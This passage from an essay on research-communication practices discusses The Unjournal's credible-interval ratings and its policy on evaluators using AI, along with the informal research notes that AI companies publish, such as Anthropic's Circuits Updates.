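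Evaluators give their ratings with credible intervals. A 90% credible interval is a range that the evaluator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the right value. Suppose, in an invented example, that one evaluator rates a paper 70 out of 100 with an interval from 60 to 80, and another rates it 50 with an interval from 30 to 70. The simple average is 60. But if both are well calibrated and their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, each rating should count in proportion to one over the square of its interval's width. The first interval is half as wide, so the first rating should get four times the weight:

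(4 × 70 + 1 × 50) / 5 = 66

If the first evaluator is simply overconfident, the simple average may be better. Nobody could do this calculation with ICML's confidence scores.

These intervals are closer to the forum's credences than anything in the Alignment journal, but they express an evaluator's view of a paper's quality, not an author's probability that a claim is true. They are also hard to score, because nobody finds out a paper's true quality. The Unjournal tests its ratings partly by comparing them with measures such as the rank of the journal that publishes a paper. This could show whether evaluators can predict what journals will accept, but acceptance also depends on novelty, so it would be weaker evidence that evaluators can tell which claims are true.

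In very preliminary tests on a few dozen evaluations, the strongest language models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as closely as human evaluators agreed with one another. The models may be good judges, or the human evaluators may not agree very closely. The Unjournal encourages evaluators to use AI for extensive checks, discourages them from using it for overall ratings, and asks them to disclose what they used. An undisclosed machine-written rating would give readers the same problem as a machine-written epistemic status note.

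The Unjournal also partly keeps the published update, because authors can concede a point in their response, where readers of the evaluation will see it. It is open to unusual formats. In the discussion of *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, one organiser was eager to evaluate websites with expandable explanations and documents that show the code behind each result. These formats would let readers check an author's reasoning in the way Muehlhauser recommends.

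Technical alignment research is mostly outside The Unjournal's scope. Its *Research candidates for evaluation* lists economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy research, including AI governance and catastrophic risks. The Unjournal could therefore suit some of the strategy work that the Alignment journal is unlikely to review.

### Research notes from AI companies

AI companies also publish informal notes about unfinished work. Anthropic's interpretability team posts collections of short results called Circuits Updates. In its 2025 updates, the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. In a March 2025 post on sparse autoencoders, a Google DeepMind team shared findings that it didn't think suited a paper but that other researchers might find useful.

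These warnings serve as epistemic status notes, although they aren't labelled that way. They let researchers share small or disappointing results that they might never write up formally, but they have the usual weakness of a single header and don't give probabilities. DeepMind's post also served as a published update.

Such notes needn't go through a venue's peer review, and the company decides what to release. If it warns that an experiment is preliminary, readers still can't tell which other experiments it chose not to mention.

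Nobody seems to have tested whether readers give these results less weight because of the warnings. Readers may like having the notes. In the comments on *Announcing*, a post introducing OpenAI's alignment research blog, one reader was pleased that OpenAI seemed to be following Anthropic's example, but was less keen on the Google DeepMind alignment team's blog, which was written more for the general public and mostly presented finished papers.
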